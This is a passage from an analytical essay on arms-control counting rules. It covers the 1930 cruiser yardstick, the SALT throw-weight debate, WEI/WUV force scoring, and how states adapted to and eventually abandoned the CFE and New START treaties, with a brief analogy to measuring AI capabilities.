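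The American allowance still contained an exchange rate between heavy and light cruisers. The United States could have 18 heavy cruisers within a total of 323,500 tons of cruisers, or 15 within a total of 339,000 tons, which was also Britain's total. If it gave up three heavy cruisers, it would therefore gain 45,500 tons of light ones. The American delegation had considered a different trade in January, when it dropped three heavy cruisers from the Board's plan and added 35,000 tons of light ones. The two trades imply very different values for the 6-inch gun.

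| Basis | Light tonnage exchanged for 30,000 tons of heavy cruisers | Implied value of a 6-inch ton |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's gun factor, 1929 | 31,250 | 0.96 |
| American delegation's plan, January 1930 | 35,000 | 0.86 |
| Option in the 1930 treaty | 45,500 | 0.66 |

For 30 new cruisers of 7,500 tons each, the first rate gives 216,000 equivalent tons and the last gives 148,500, a difference of nearly seven heavy cruisers. Nothing learned about naval guns between the two proposals justified the change. Britain probably wanted fewer American heavy cruisers badly enough to concede light tonnage for each one the United States gave up. If so, the negotiators reached a bargain first, and the coefficient was only a result of its terms.

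By February 1930 Stimson was talking about the yardstick's "futility". Jones replied that he had meant the yardstick only for particular building programmes at a particular time.

The yardstick had nevertheless got the two governments talking again. After Geneva, each had taken the other's demands as proof of bad faith. A formula let MacDonald concede parity in principle while his navy kept more ships, and let Hoover accept a larger British fleet without admitting that it was stronger. Within five months of Gibson's speech, they had reduced the quarrel to three ships, few enough to take to a conference. The change of government in Britain also helped, since MacDonald's Labour Party had just won office promising to cut naval spending. But the previous Conservative government had let the talks fail over the same cruisers, and the promise of a formula let the new government agree to a principle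 before anyone had to agree on a number.

### The case for throw-weight

The argument over throw-weight began with SALT I, which counted launchers and allowed the Soviet Union more of them. Many Americans thought this unfair. In July 1972 William Van Cleave, a former adviser to the American delegation, told a Senate committee hearing, with Senator Henry Jackson presiding, that the agreement also allowed the Soviet side much more throw-weight (Van Cleave, 1972, *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*). Jackson then won an amendment asking that any future treaty give the United States levels of "intercontinental strategic forces" no lower than the Soviet Union's. The amendment did not specify how to measure those levels.

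Jackson's allies answered that counting launchers ignored the size of the missiles, and the Soviet ones were far bigger. Friel (2012), using figures from the years when SALT II was still unfinished, put the throw-weight of the main Soviet types at 7,000 pounds and at 15,000 to 20,000 pounds, between three and a half and ten times that of the American Minuteman. The United States was ahead in warheads, with more than 10,000 to the Soviet Union's roughly 5,000. But larger missiles had room for more warheads, so on this view throw-weight was a better guide to how many each side could deploy later.

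James Schlesinger, defence secretary from 1973 to 1975, was the most persistent advocate inside the government. The U.S. Department of Defense's official history, *SALT II*, sets out his reasoning. Large missiles could carry several warheads, each powerful enough to destroy a silo. Once Soviet engineers added better guidance, a surprise attack could wipe out the Minuteman force. He told the National Security Council in 1974 that if Soviet warheads landed within a quarter of a nautical mile of their targets, about 100 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive. He dismissed the argument that the United States led in MIRVed missiles, because the small warheads on its submarines could not destroy a hardened silo.

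Paul Nitze, a former SALT negotiator, made the clearest case for limiting throw-weight as well as launchers. In *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism*, he imagined both sides scrapping their ICBMs and building thousands of new ones with a throw-weight of no more than 200 pounds each. Each missile could destroy at most one silo, and some would always fail, so an attacker would use up more missiles than it destroyed and neither side would gain by striking first. A limit on launchers alone does not ensure this. In January 1976, Nitze published charts in *Foreign Affairs* that projected an enormous Soviet lead in throw-weight within a decade. The following year, he warned President Carter that cutting launchers without cutting throw-weight would make nuclear war more likely, according to "The Nitze Scenario," a chapter in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*.

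### The reply

After the Vladivostok meeting of 1974, Jan Lodal, who ran the National Security Council's working group on SALT, wrote in a draft fact sheet that throw-weight was one of several measures of strategic power, and that the United States led in accuracy, warheads and bombers.

An example in *Time* shows how much the choice of measure mattered. It compared three Soviet SS-9 missiles, each with a single 25-megaton warhead, with one Minuteman III carrying three small warheads with a total yield of 0.6 megatons. The Soviet missiles had 125 times the explosive power but could only hit the same targets, and they used three launchers to the Americans' one. The American warheads could land within a quarter of a mile of the target, against half a mile for the Soviet ones, and much of the Soviet throw-weight was there to make up for this poorer accuracy.

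Kissinger and the CIA director, William Colby, made a different objection. They argued that an attack on the Minuteman force would make no sense, because even if it destroyed every missile, American submarines and bombers could still devastate the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already described a successful strike on the force as "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Schlesinger did not deny that the submarines would survive, but he wanted to protect the land-based missiles because they were the only ones the United States could quickly retarget for a limited attack. The disagreement was about what the missiles were for, so more data on their size would not have resolved it.

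Pentagon officials had also undercut the case for limiting throw-weight. In 1972 they argued that only limits on accuracy could save Minuteman, because a sufficiently accurate missile does not need a big warhead and so, eventually, does not need a large throw-weight. If they were right, a cap on throw-weight would have become less useful every year. Nitze had good reason not to propose a cap on accuracy, which was "inherently unverifiable". Throw-weight was also only a proxy, if a closer one than the launcher, but the other side could at least estimate it from flight tests.

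### Everybody's favourite measure

Between late 1973 and early 1974, American officials turned the argument into a proposal for an equal limit on the throw-weight of MIRVed missiles. The Pentagon and the National Security Council preferred versions that set the limit for land-based missiles at 1.3 million pounds on each side, exactly the throw-weight of the 550 Minuteman IIIs that the United States already planned to have.

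By Friel's figures, the same 1.3 million pounds would have allowed the Soviet Union about 185 missiles of the 7,000-pound class, or between 65 and 87 of the largest kind. The limit was equal in pounds, but it would have cut the Soviet programme severely without requiring the United States to give up anything. Kissinger's own staff had said that an earlier set of options required little or no American sacrifice. The Soviet side rejected equal MIRVed throw-weight at the summit of June and July 1974.

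Soviet proposals were no more generous. One from October 1973 would have stopped the American Trident programme and banned nuclear missiles carried by aircraft, two areas in which the United States was ahead. A year later Brezhnev proposed allowing the Soviet Union 2,400 launchers and the United States 2,200, arguing that Britain and France had missiles too. Kissinger told President Ford that each government saw the other's offer as self-serving.

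Within Washington, the choice of measure also followed institutional roles. Schlesinger's department, which had to plan for fighting a limited war, argued for throw-weight. Kissinger, who had to get an agreement, preferred counting launchers and MIRVed missiles because the Soviet Union might accept limits on them. Paul Warnke, who wanted to slow the arms race and later became Carter's chief negotiator, thought that matching Soviet programmes "would not mean anything in military terms". These differences do not show that any of them was insincere. Schlesinger's worry about large MIRVed missiles was reasonable, and the Soviet Union later deployed them. But his measure left out American accuracy, which threatened Soviet silos, just as Lodal's list gave most weight to areas where the United States led.

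Even within a single meeting, the discussion moved between throw-weight and missile counts. Schlesinger insisted that throw-weight was the true measure of power, then called 300 additional Soviet MIRVed missiles strategically meaningless. "I would like to take you on in that debate," Ford told him. Ford had to defend a treaty to the public, who could picture 300 missiles more easily than a million pounds of payload.

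The Vladivostok accord set equal numbers of launchers but did not limit throw-weight. Schlesinger took this calmly because the United States was now free to build bigger missiles of its own. *A New Approach to Arms Control*, a Reagan-era essay in Time, later said the real flaw of SALT II was that it limited delivery vehicles just as warheads were becoming more numerous and more accurate.

### Measurement or bargaining?

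The yardstick gives some support to the idea that formulas fail because nobody can measure potency. Jones and the General Board were on the same side and had the same facts, but they could not agree on how fast a ship loses its value. The worth of a gun varied with firing range, from well below Jones's figure to above 1. Measuring AI cyber capability poses the same problem, since somebody would have to decide which test conditions to treat as normal.

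Throw-weight is the better test, though, because it is a physical weight and involves no judgement about quality. American analysts could estimate it well enough to argue about, and the Soviet government presumably knew its own figures precisely. The 1974 proposal failed anyway, because the Soviet Union would have borne the whole cut. In 1991 it accepted a similarly one-sided cap in START I. Better access to test data helped, but the larger change was that the Soviet government had become willing to accept a loss it had refused in 1974.

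States have also agreed on coefficients that nobody could defend as measurements, such as START I's different rates for American and Soviet bombers and the 1930 treaty's option for three heavy cruisers. These figures were set by bargaining and applied to a short list of known ships or aircraft. A general formula is harder to accept because a government has to sign it before knowing which future weapons it will favour.

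So the bargaining problem seems more fundamental than the measurement problem, though poor measurement makes it worse. If an experiment could show that a 6-inch gun is worth 0.8 of an 8-inch gun, the side disadvantaged by that result might still refuse to sign, but it could not easily claim that the value was 0.6. Without such an experiment, each side can sincerely argue for the value that suits it and find admirals who agree.

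A plain count sets every coefficient to one, which also favors some sides over others, as it did in Europe in 1990. But the two sides do not have to argue over whether a coefficient should be 0.96 or 0.66, and neither has to tell the other how good it thinks its own weapons are.

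## Scoring models of military strength and what they say about crude counts

Analysts outside the negotiations had an easier job because they did not need an opponent to accept their coefficients. They could choose their own, score both sides' forces and compare the totals with a plain count. If the coefficients are roughly right, the difference is an estimate of the count's error.

### Scoring a division

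In the 1970s a US Army agency devised WEI/WUV, a widely used system for scoring ground forces. It is named after the two numbers it uses, the weapon effectiveness index and the weighted unit value. *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe* (Lussier 1988), a Congressional Budget Office study, uses the system to score an example division.

The Army began by comparing each weapon with a standard weapon of the same kind, on firepower, mobility and ability to survive an attack. The standard tank was the American M60A1, with an index of 1.00. The M60A3, which had better fire control, got 1.11, the M1 got 1.31 and the M1A1, then the newest, got 1.34. The Army then pooled military experts' opinions to weight each kind of weapon by its contribution to a unit's mission. For defensive operations in Europe, a tank got a weight of 94 and a rifle got 3.7, which the example rounds to 4.

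The division's score is the number of weapons, times the index, times the weight, added up over every kind of weapon.

| Weapons | Number × index | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 363 | 94 | 34,122 |
| Antitank weapons | 344 | 73 | 25,112 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 228 | 71 | 16,188 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 500 | 30 | 15,000 |
| Rifles and machine guns | 2,522 | 4 | 10,088 |
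| Artillery | 96 | 99 | 9,504 |
| Attack helicopters | 53 | 109 | 5,777 |
| Mortars | 94 | 55 | 5,170 |
| Air defence guns | 24 | 56 | 1,344 |
| Total | | | 122,305 |

The last step turns the score into a common unit, the armoured division equivalent. A standard US armoured division scores 130,458, so this division is worth 122,305 ÷ 130,458, or 0.94 equivalents.

In this model, tank quality makes little difference. The division has 150 M60A3s and 150 M1s. Replacing every M60A3 with an M1 would add 2,820 points and raise the division from 0.94 to 0.96, a gain of only about 2 percent. A treaty that counted all tanks alike would not reflect that gain. Leaving out whole kinds of weapon matters more, because nearly a third of the score comes from weapons that the CFE Treaty did not limit, mostly antitank missiles and small arms.

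The M1A1's index may be too low, however. It is only a third higher than that of an American tank of the early 1960s, which is hard to reconcile with the M1A1's decisive advantage over the T-72 in the Gulf War.

### What the scores did to the Warsaw Pact's lead

The Warsaw Pact could bring 121 divisions to a war in central Europe and NATO could bring 72, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. In armoured division equivalents, Lussier put the totals at 75 and 49, or 1.5 to 1. Counting divisions slightly exaggerated the Pact's lead. Part of the correction came from the size of the divisions, not the quality of their weapons, since a Soviet tank division had about 10,500 soldiers and an American heavy division more than 16,000. The error was much larger for some countries. France had about a fifth of NATO's divisions (15 of 72) but only 8 percent of its score.

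Assumptions about who would fight, and how soon, changed the ratio far more than the weights did. If NATO mobilised at once, France joined, and Poland and Czechoslovakia stayed out, the Pact's advantage never exceeded 1.3 to 1. If NATO waited a week and France stayed out, the advantage passed 3.7 to 1 on the second day.

The results for aircraft were similar. NATO estimated that the Pact had 10,400 combat aircraft in Europe and NATO had 5,700, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. Scores that allowed for range, speed, payload, electronics and age reduced the ratio to 1.6. Adding the reinforcements each side could fly in, including more than 1,400 aircraft from the United States, brought it down to 1.1.

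*Budgetary and Military Effects of a Treaty Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe* (Lussier 1990) applied the same methods to NATO's proposal for the CFE Treaty two months before the signing. All ratios below are the Warsaw Pact's strength divided by NATO's.

| Measure | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks, plain count | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Ground forces, weighted score | 1.6 | 1.0 |
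| Combat aircraft, plain count | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Air forces, weighted score | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The tank count and the ground score cover different forces, so the difference between 2.6 and 1.6 can't be read as the effect of better NATO tanks. The tank count covers everything between the Atlantic and the Urals. The ground score covers only forces that could reach central Europe after full mobilisation, including American divisions based at home, which the treaty did not limit. The aircraft rows also differ in coverage, because only the score includes reinforcements.

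It is safer to compare each side's cut in tanks with its loss of score. The proposal would have removed 67 percent of the Pact's tanks but only about 33 of its 75 armoured division equivalents, or 44 percent. NATO would have lost 13 percent of its tanks and 7 percent of its ground score. On these assumptions, the tank figures made the Pact's cut look about 1.5 times as large as it was, and NATO's nearly twice as large.

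Equal numbers of aircraft would have given NATO a lead in the air of about 1.4 to 1, because its aircraft were better and its American reinforcements were exempt. NATO proposed a limit of 5,200 aircraft for each alliance, which was tighter than the final treaty's 6,800. The model's inputs also went out of date quickly. Lussier used an estimate of 59,800 Pact tanks, but the Pact declared 33,191 at the signing.

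The 1988 study also estimated that giving American units more of the newest tanks, helicopters and rocket launchers would have cost about $48 billion over 20 years and reduced the Pact's advantage by 2 percent. In its model, this modernisation, which a plain count could not register, had the same effect as adding one division for roughly the same money.

### The Soviet version

Soviet staffs had the same difficulty. Two officers, G. Perventsev and D. Sokolov, described it in a secret 1968 article, which the CIA translated as *Military Thought (USSR)* (1976). They pointed out that if one side has twice as many tanks and the other has three times as much heavy artillery, a commander cannot tell from the separate ratios which side is stronger.

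They proposed the division as the unit, since every army has divisions and a division contains almost every kind of weapon. They calculated their weights from a mathematical model of a battle rather than by pooling expert opinion. In the model, a Soviet division and an enemy division meet while both are advancing, and from this they worked out how many Soviet divisions each foreign one was worth. They called the results "coefficients of commensurability". One version of the American mechanised division was worth 1.29 Soviet motorised rifle divisions, a West German one 1.38 and a Dutch one 0.40.

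In the Soviet example, 18 Soviet divisions face eight Western ones, a ratio of 2.25 to 1. Weighting changes the totals to 17.7 and 10.09, or 1.75 to 1. The Soviet method lowered the ratio by about a fifth, while Lussier's lowered it by about a tenth. The two results are not strictly comparable, because they describe forces 20 years apart and the Soviet coefficients include short-range nuclear missiles. But analysts on both sides concluded that a plain count of divisions made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was.

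Agreement on the direction of the error would not have given negotiators a number to use. The Soviet authors also warned that staffs would have to recompute the coefficients whenever a division's equipment changed. A military staff can do that on its own, but treaty parties would have to renegotiate.

### Yield and accuracy

For nuclear weapons, analysts could start from physics. The blast of an explosion spreads through a volume, so the distance at which it reaches a given pressure grows only with the cube root of the yield. The area within that distance grows with the square of the cube root, which gives a measure called equivalent megatonnage:

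equivalent megatonnage = yield^(2/3)

A one-megaton warhead scores 1. Eight warheads of one-eighth of a megaton each score 0.25, for a total of 2, so they could flatten twice the area with the same total yield. This is one reason a missile with MIRVs was more dangerous than a missile with a single warhead of the same total yield.

Accuracy matters more against a silo, which is small and hardened. The CIA's K, a lethality score, is equivalent megatonnage divided by the square of the CEP, so halving the miss distance raises K as much as increasing the yield eightfold. A warhead with eight times the yield would probably need a bigger missile, which might exceed a limit on throw-weight, but counts of launchers or warheads don't change when guidance improves.

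Time's comparison of three Soviet SS-9 missiles with one Minuteman III shows the effect of each refinement. The figures below assume that each of the Minuteman's three warheads had a yield of 0.2 megatons.

| Measure | Three SS-9s relative to one Minuteman III |
|---|---|
| Launchers | 3 |
| Warheads | 1 |
| Total yield | 125 |
| Equivalent megatonnage | 25 |
| Lethality against silos | 6.25 |

Even the last figure can mislead, because nobody can destroy a silo more than once. If R is the distance within which the blast destroys the silo, the chance that a reliable warhead lands close enough is:

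chance of destruction = 1 − 0.5^((R ÷ CEP)²)

When R equals the CEP, the chance is 50 percent. Halving the CEP raises it to 94 percent. Halving it again quadruples the lethality score again, but the chance can rise by only six more percentage points. It therefore made sense for the CIA to cap the score of any single weapon, although the level of the cap was still a judgement.

R also depends on the silo. Leitenberg (2026) notes that a missile of moderate accuracy and yield may threaten a Soviet silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch, but probably not one hardened to 2,000. The extra hardening cuts R roughly in half, so a missile with a 50 percent chance of destroying the weaker silo would have about a 16 percent chance of destroying the stronger one, even though its lethality score would be the same.

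Researchers have not settled on one of these measures. The data set behind Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2025) lists warheads, equivalent megatonnage and a separate index of the potential to attack military targets. Soviet analysts had at least four measures, from a plain ratio of numbers to one with a full set of quality factors. Researchers can reasonably use several, since cities and silos are different targets, but negotiators writing a treaty with a single ceiling have to choose one measure.

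### What the ground scores leave out

The nuclear formulas describe how blast behaves, but the ground scores depend much more on opinion. Lussier acknowledged that they cover weapons but leave out training, leadership, morale, supply, terrain and strategy. American reservists trained every year, while Soviet reservists generally had no refresher training after their first term of service. Lussier asked whether one American reservist should therefore count as two Soviet reservists or one and a half, and treated the answer as a matter of opinion.

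Lussier argued that small errors in the weapon scores should cancel out because they affect both sides. That is plausible for a misjudged tank index, but not for supply. NATO spent more on supply than the Pact did, so the scores probably understated NATO's strength.

The arithmetic also treats every additional weapon as equally useful, so the thousandth tank adds as much as the first. An M1 scores about 123 points, as much as 31 rifles. A planner who took the scores literally would fill a division with whichever weapon gave the most points per dollar. Lussier warned against using the scores that way.

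The Army's method allowed different weights for attack and defence, so an analyst had to pick a mission before adding anything up. Even then, the resulting ratio did not settle who would win. Many experts thought an attacker needed at least three to one at the point of attack, but their estimates of what it needed across the whole front ran from 1.2 to 2. The Pact's 1.6 fell in the middle of that range, so two analysts could accept every weight and still disagree about whether NATO was in danger.

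Nobody could check the scores against the war they described. The Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* reports that the Defense Department widely adopted WEI/WUV, then gradually abandoned it for official use because it was too subjective. The institute, which studies historical battles, finds no clear historical source for the three-to-one rule and reports that the historical evidence shows no correlation between force ratios and casualty rates. It is not a neutral critic, because it has its own approach to modelling combat, but Lussier had already conceded that the scores could not predict a war's outcome.

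The Army did not give up on scores altogether. Its staff college printed tables of planning factors for students in the 1980s and 1990s, and in 2012 it produced a new spreadsheet that again used scores for combat units. Planners apparently thought a doubtful score was better than none. An army can tolerate doubtful scores in its own planning because a commander is free to overrule them, but the parties to a treaty are bound by its ceiling.

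### A weighted treaty for Europe

Lippert would nevertheless build a score into a future treaty between NATO and Russia. The proposal takes one infantry soldier as the unit, with a score of 1, and rates everything else against that soldier. An unarmed utility vehicle might score 5. The total for a state or an alliance is:

T = E × (100 + Em − Es) ÷ 100 + P × (100 + Pm − Ps) ÷ 100

E is the combined score of all equipment and P is the number of personnel. Em and Pm are percentage bonuses for things such as good maintenance, training or morale, and Es and Ps are deductions for the lack of them.

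These percentages account for much of what WEI/WUV left out, but small judgements can have large effects. If an alliance's equipment scores a million points, a five percent bonus for maintenance adds 50,000 points, as much as 400 tanks at 125 points each. An inspector could not verify a bonus like that by looking at a base.

Lippert admits that the scoring is substantially subjective. One analyst might give Russia's T-14 tank 105 points and another 125. For a force of 1,500 such tanks, they would differ by 30,000 points, equivalent to 30,000 soldiers. Lippert also expects disputes over which capabilities to include, and a lot of work to list and score every version of every weapon.

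In return, the parties could trade off different kinds of weapons against each other. Lippert's example limits Russia to 1,500 tanks and 200 combat aircraft, and NATO to 700 tanks and 400 aircraft. The parties could also recalculate the balance when a state changed alliances, a situation the CFE Treaty handled badly. A neutral international organisation would monitor the balance, perhaps with inspection powers like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

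To avoid repeating the quarrel over the 1929 yardstick, the parties would at least need to agree on a score for every existing weapon before signing and print the scores in the treaty, as START I did with its rates for bombers. They would then argue about those weapons only once. New weapons would be harder to score, because a consensus rule like the CFE Treaty's would let their owner block a score it disliked. Neutral scorers would need the power to overrule the owner, and data on armour and sensors that states did not have to disclose in 1990. The parties would probably also have to drop the percentages for morale and training. They could still disagree about who appointed the scorers.

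The two sides may not need to agree on scores. Suppose that in Lippert's example Russia privately values a combat aircraft at three tanks, while NATO values it at five.

| Whose values | Russia's force, in tanks | NATO's force, in tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's | 2,100 | 1,900 |
| NATO's | 2,500 | 2,700 |

Each side believes it comes out ahead, so both can sign. If they swapped values, each would believe it was behind. A neutral figure of four would make the forces exactly equal, but it would probably persuade neither side. In both cases, the treaty would list only tanks and aircraft.

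The Congressional Budget Office used its scores in much this way in 1990. It could tell Congress roughly how far equal numbers would shift the balance, and in whose favour, under stated assumptions. The Soviet Union did not have to agree to the scores, such as the 1.31 assigned to an M1.

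## What states did once the rules were in force

A scoring model can estimate how far a plain count misleads on the day a treaty takes effect, but it cannot predict what governments will later do with whatever the count does not limit. Forces would have changed without a treaty too, so interpreting what governments did takes some care. The most useful evidence is often what a government had decided before it signed.

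### Cruisers built to the limit

The Washington treaty of 1922 restrained the ships whose total tonnage it capped. The US Navy's General Board had wanted battle fleets of a million tons each for the United States and Britain. According to Braisted, the treaty set a target of 535,000 tons each and imposed a ten-year pause in battleship building.

The powers then competed in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. By 1927 the British Empire was building 13 ships of the largest permitted kind. Japan was building or planning eight, and the United States had laid down two of the eight that Congress authorised in 1924. After the Geneva talks failed that summer, the American programme grew to 23.

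Captain A. H. Van Keuren, a naval constructor who advised the American delegation in London in 1930, called the heavy cruiser "an artificial type" that broke the rules of good design. The General Board had insisted on high speed and 8-inch guns, and designers could fit both within 10,000 tons only by giving up protection.

The treaty was only partly responsible. The Board ranked the big cruiser second only to the battleship and valued its long range, so it would probably have asked for large cruisers anyway. Britain is better evidence that the limit shaped what navies built, by turning the maximum size into something close to a standard. Britain did not need large cruisers, but by 1927 it was building more of the largest kind than anyone else, presumably because its rivals were free to build them too.

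Navies also improved the ships they already had. The United States planned to let the guns on some of its battleships fire at a higher angle, which would increase their range without adding a ship to the count, and Britain objected. In 1925 the U.S. Navy's General Board opposed even discussing limits on improvements to existing ships, partly to avoid more such disputes.

The London treaty of 1930 closed the largest gap by limiting cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Braisted thinks the United States gained mainly because Japan, which was ahead in completed cruisers, had to stop or sharply reduce its building while the United States caught up. Admiral William Pratt, the delegation's senior naval adviser, doubted that Congress would pay for all the ships the old ratio allowed by 1936, so a limit on Japan helped the US Navy more than permission to build.

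### Launchers froze and warheads multiplied

Under SALT I, the number of Soviet launchers barely changed in seven years, while warheads on both sides increased steeply. *The SALT Process* (Moynihan 1979), a critical account by a US senator, quotes testimony from the Pentagon official William Perry that each side had added about 3,000 warheads since 1972.

| | 1972 | About 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile launchers | 2,358, some under construction | 2,348 |
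| Soviet warheads | about 2,000 | about 5,000 |
| American warheads | about 7,000 | more than 10,000 |

The Soviet figure for 1972 is probably a little low, since the launchers alone would have held more than 2,000 warheads once all were finished. Even so, the Soviet total at least doubled without any increase in launchers.

The change was greatest in the largest silos. In 1972 the Soviet Union had 308 heavy SS-9 missiles with one warhead each. By Lowenthal's estimate, the SS-18s that replaced them carried 2,108 warheads in the early 1980s, nearly seven times as many in the same number of launchers.

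The United States thought it had prevented the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with heavy ones, but Soviet engineers were able to fit the much larger SS-19 into a slightly enlarged SS-11 silo. When the State Department complained, the Soviet side replied that nothing in the agreement prohibited this, and Moynihan concedes that nothing did. The United States had also allowed the Soviet Union more submarine missiles because Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The new SS-N-8 missile later proved to have enough range to hit American targets from the Barents Sea, off the Soviet coast.

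Neither case was a violation. Moynihan found no conclusive proof of any major Soviet breach and wrote, "By and large, what they agreed not to do they did not do." But the Soviet Union ignored what the Americans had only said they hoped for.

#### What was already decided

SALT I did not cause the American MIRV programme. President Johnson had decided to go ahead with it, and the Nixon administration made the decision irrevocable, as Kissinger later wrote in Time. He gave three reasons: MIRVs were the only funded offensive programme available to counter the Soviet missile build-up, the administration doubted that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American silos, and Soviet negotiators had ignored hints about a ban. Kissinger had his own conduct to defend, but the order of events supports his main point. He added that the launcher totals in SALT I matched the force the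 Pentagon had chosen long before the talks. The freeze therefore did not deprive the United States of any launchers it had wanted.

The Soviet programme probably did not depend on the treaty either. Brezhnev told Nixon in 1972 that the Soviet Union would press ahead with whatever the agreement did not control. Perry believed Moscow was so committed to modernising its land-based missiles that it would reject any proposal that prevented this, as it had rejected Carter's in March 1977.

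The treaty may still have added to the growth. With launchers frozen, a state that wanted more missile warheads had to put more of them on each missile. Presidents also promised new weapons while seeking support for the agreements. Nixon followed SALT I with a call for a strong modernisation programme, and Carter followed SALT II with plans for 200 MX missiles, each with ten warheads. The Federation of American Scientists, which favoured arms control, argued that SALT itself had led to the decision to match Soviet throw-weight. Moynihan compared the process to a stream that speeds up when forced into a narrow channel. This account of the politics is plausible, but it is hard to say how many of the roughly 6,000 new warheads it explains.

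The freeze probably stopped the Soviet Union from building some submarines. American officials had forecast 18 to 23 more modern missile submarines than the agreed ceiling allowed. At about 15 launchers per submarine, the average implied by the ceilings, these would have carried roughly 275 to 350 launchers. The forecast came from a government defending its own agreement, and the Soviet Union might have slowed down anyway. If the forecast was right, the rule reduced the number of launchers, but by much less than the number of warheads grew.

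### Tanks that moved and tanks that changed hands

The Soviet Union began adjusting to the CFE Treaty before signing it. At the signing, the Warsaw Pact declared about 18,300 fewer tanks than NATO had estimated it had in 1989. If NATO's estimate was accurate, at most that many tanks were moved east of the Urals in between. The true number was lower, because part of the drop came from East Germany leaving the Pact and from unilateral cuts that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had already begun.

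The treaty did not forbid these moves, and they served part of its purpose. The tanks beyond the Urals still existed, but they were poorly placed for a surprise attack on Germany. Bringing thousands of them back would have taken time and given NATO some warning.

The transfers to the navy challenged the counting rule more directly, because the equipment stayed in the area and only its owner changed. To settle that dispute, the Soviet Union agreed in June 1991 to cut another 3,738 items, equal to about 11 percent of the cuts the Warsaw Pact already faced. The other states had no comparable claim on equipment that had left the area before the signing.

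NATO states adapted by passing newer equipment to allies, who scrapped their oldest to stay within their limits. On the US Army's index, an ally that replaced a hundred M60A1 tanks with a hundred M60A3s would raise its tank score by 11 percent but still report the same number of tanks. The alliance could therefore meet its overall ceiling by destroying its least valuable tanks.

The longest dispute was over where equipment could be placed. The treaty set special limits for the northern and southern edges of Europe, known as the flanks, and after the Soviet Union broke up, these limits restricted where Russia could put equipment within its own territory. *CFE and Military Stability in Europe* (Peters 1997) describes how Russia said it needed more equipment there for internal security, while Norway and Turkey insisted on compliance. In 1996 the parties kept the original numbers but applied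 them to a smaller area. Russia then exceeded even the relaxed flank limits, though it stayed within its overall total.

### The other side of the record

The treaties did well on the weapons they limited. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* reports that the parties reduced more than 52,000 items between 1992 and 2008. Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* gives estimates from 50,000 to more than 70,000, depending on the period. Inspectors had made some 2,700 visits by 1997 and about 6,000 by the end of 2008.

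By January 2007, the last year in which Russia reported in detail, both sides were well inside their limits.

| | Holdings | Limit | Share of limit used |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's 22 treaty members | 61,281 | 101,697 | 60% |
| Russia | 23,266 | 28,216 | 82% |

The treaty does not account for all of these reductions. States made more than 17,955 that it did not require, about a third of the total. Germany could have kept more than 4,000 tanks but had fewer than 350 by 2023, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why the West Should Stick with Conventional Arms Control in Europe*. The treaty's limit was not what kept Germany's tank numbers that low. Most governments wanted smaller armies after the Cold War, and many would have made cuts without a treaty.

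The treaty's own contribution was probably to let states verify each other's cuts. Each state knew what its neighbours had and could send inspectors to check. Without this information, a government might have kept old tanks in case a neighbour was hiding some. The inspections remained useful after the ceilings had stopped mattering. Even in 2023, the institute's analysis rated the data exchange and inspections as more valuable than the numerical limits.

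States also kept to the nuclear limits for long periods, even those of SALT II, which was never ratified. In the last totals exchanged under New START, for September 2022, the United States reported 659 deployed missiles and bombers and Russia reported 540, against a limit of 700.

Negotiators also closed many of the gaps that states had used, though slowly. Limits on total cruiser tonnage came eight years after the Washington treaty. The type rule and a definition of heavy missiles came seven years after SALT I, and a limit on warheads came 19 years after it. The CFE parties acted faster on soldiers, whom they had left out in 1990. In July 1992 they adopted a politically binding ceiling on each country's land-based military personnel, which for Poland was 234,000. Most of these new rules came after the growth they were meant to prevent, so they applied to larger forces than they would have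 if the first treaties had included them.

### How the European treaty ended

The CFE Treaty assigned its ceilings to two alliances, and one of them, the Warsaw Pact, dissolved before the treaty entered into force. Former Warsaw Pact members then joined NATO and brought their allowances with them. The original ceilings allowed each alliance 78,800 items. By 2007 NATO's treaty members had a combined limit of 101,697, 29 percent more. Four newer members (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia) had no limits because they were outside the treaty.

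The parties agreed on a remedy in 1999, an adapted treaty that would have replaced the alliance ceilings with national and territorial ones and required a host country's consent to foreign forces. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine approved it. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised alongside the agreement, and neither side gave way.

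Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in December 2007 and stopped providing detailed reports and accepting inspections. In 2011 the United States and its allies stopped carrying out their treaty obligations towards Russia but continued to meet them towards the other parties. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, there was no realistic prospect of restoring the treaty. Russia's withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023, and NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend the treaty. By Graef's count, 19 of the 29 remaining parties had formally given notice of suspension by the end of that year.

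In its withdrawal notice, Russia cited NATO's enlargement, the failure to ratify the 1999 agreement and Western transfers of arms, presumably to Ukraine. It did not object that the treaty counted good and bad tanks the same. The rule that failed assigned equipment to alliances, which made sense only while the alliances stayed the same.

Crude counting may have played a smaller part by making the treaty less worth saving. Its five categories left out long-range precision missiles and most of the drones that became important in the war in Ukraine. Graef argues that political disagreement prevented states from adapting the treaty to new technology, and that the lack of reform then made it less relevant. On this account, the outdated categories were mostly a symptom of the political disagreement. Negotiators on good terms could have added drones to the treaty, but even a perfect quality score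 for tanks would not have covered them.

### How New START ended, and what has followed

New START counted missile warheads more exactly than any other nuclear treaty, but its count depended on cooperation. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and without declarations and inspections the United States could no longer check how many warheads each missile carried.

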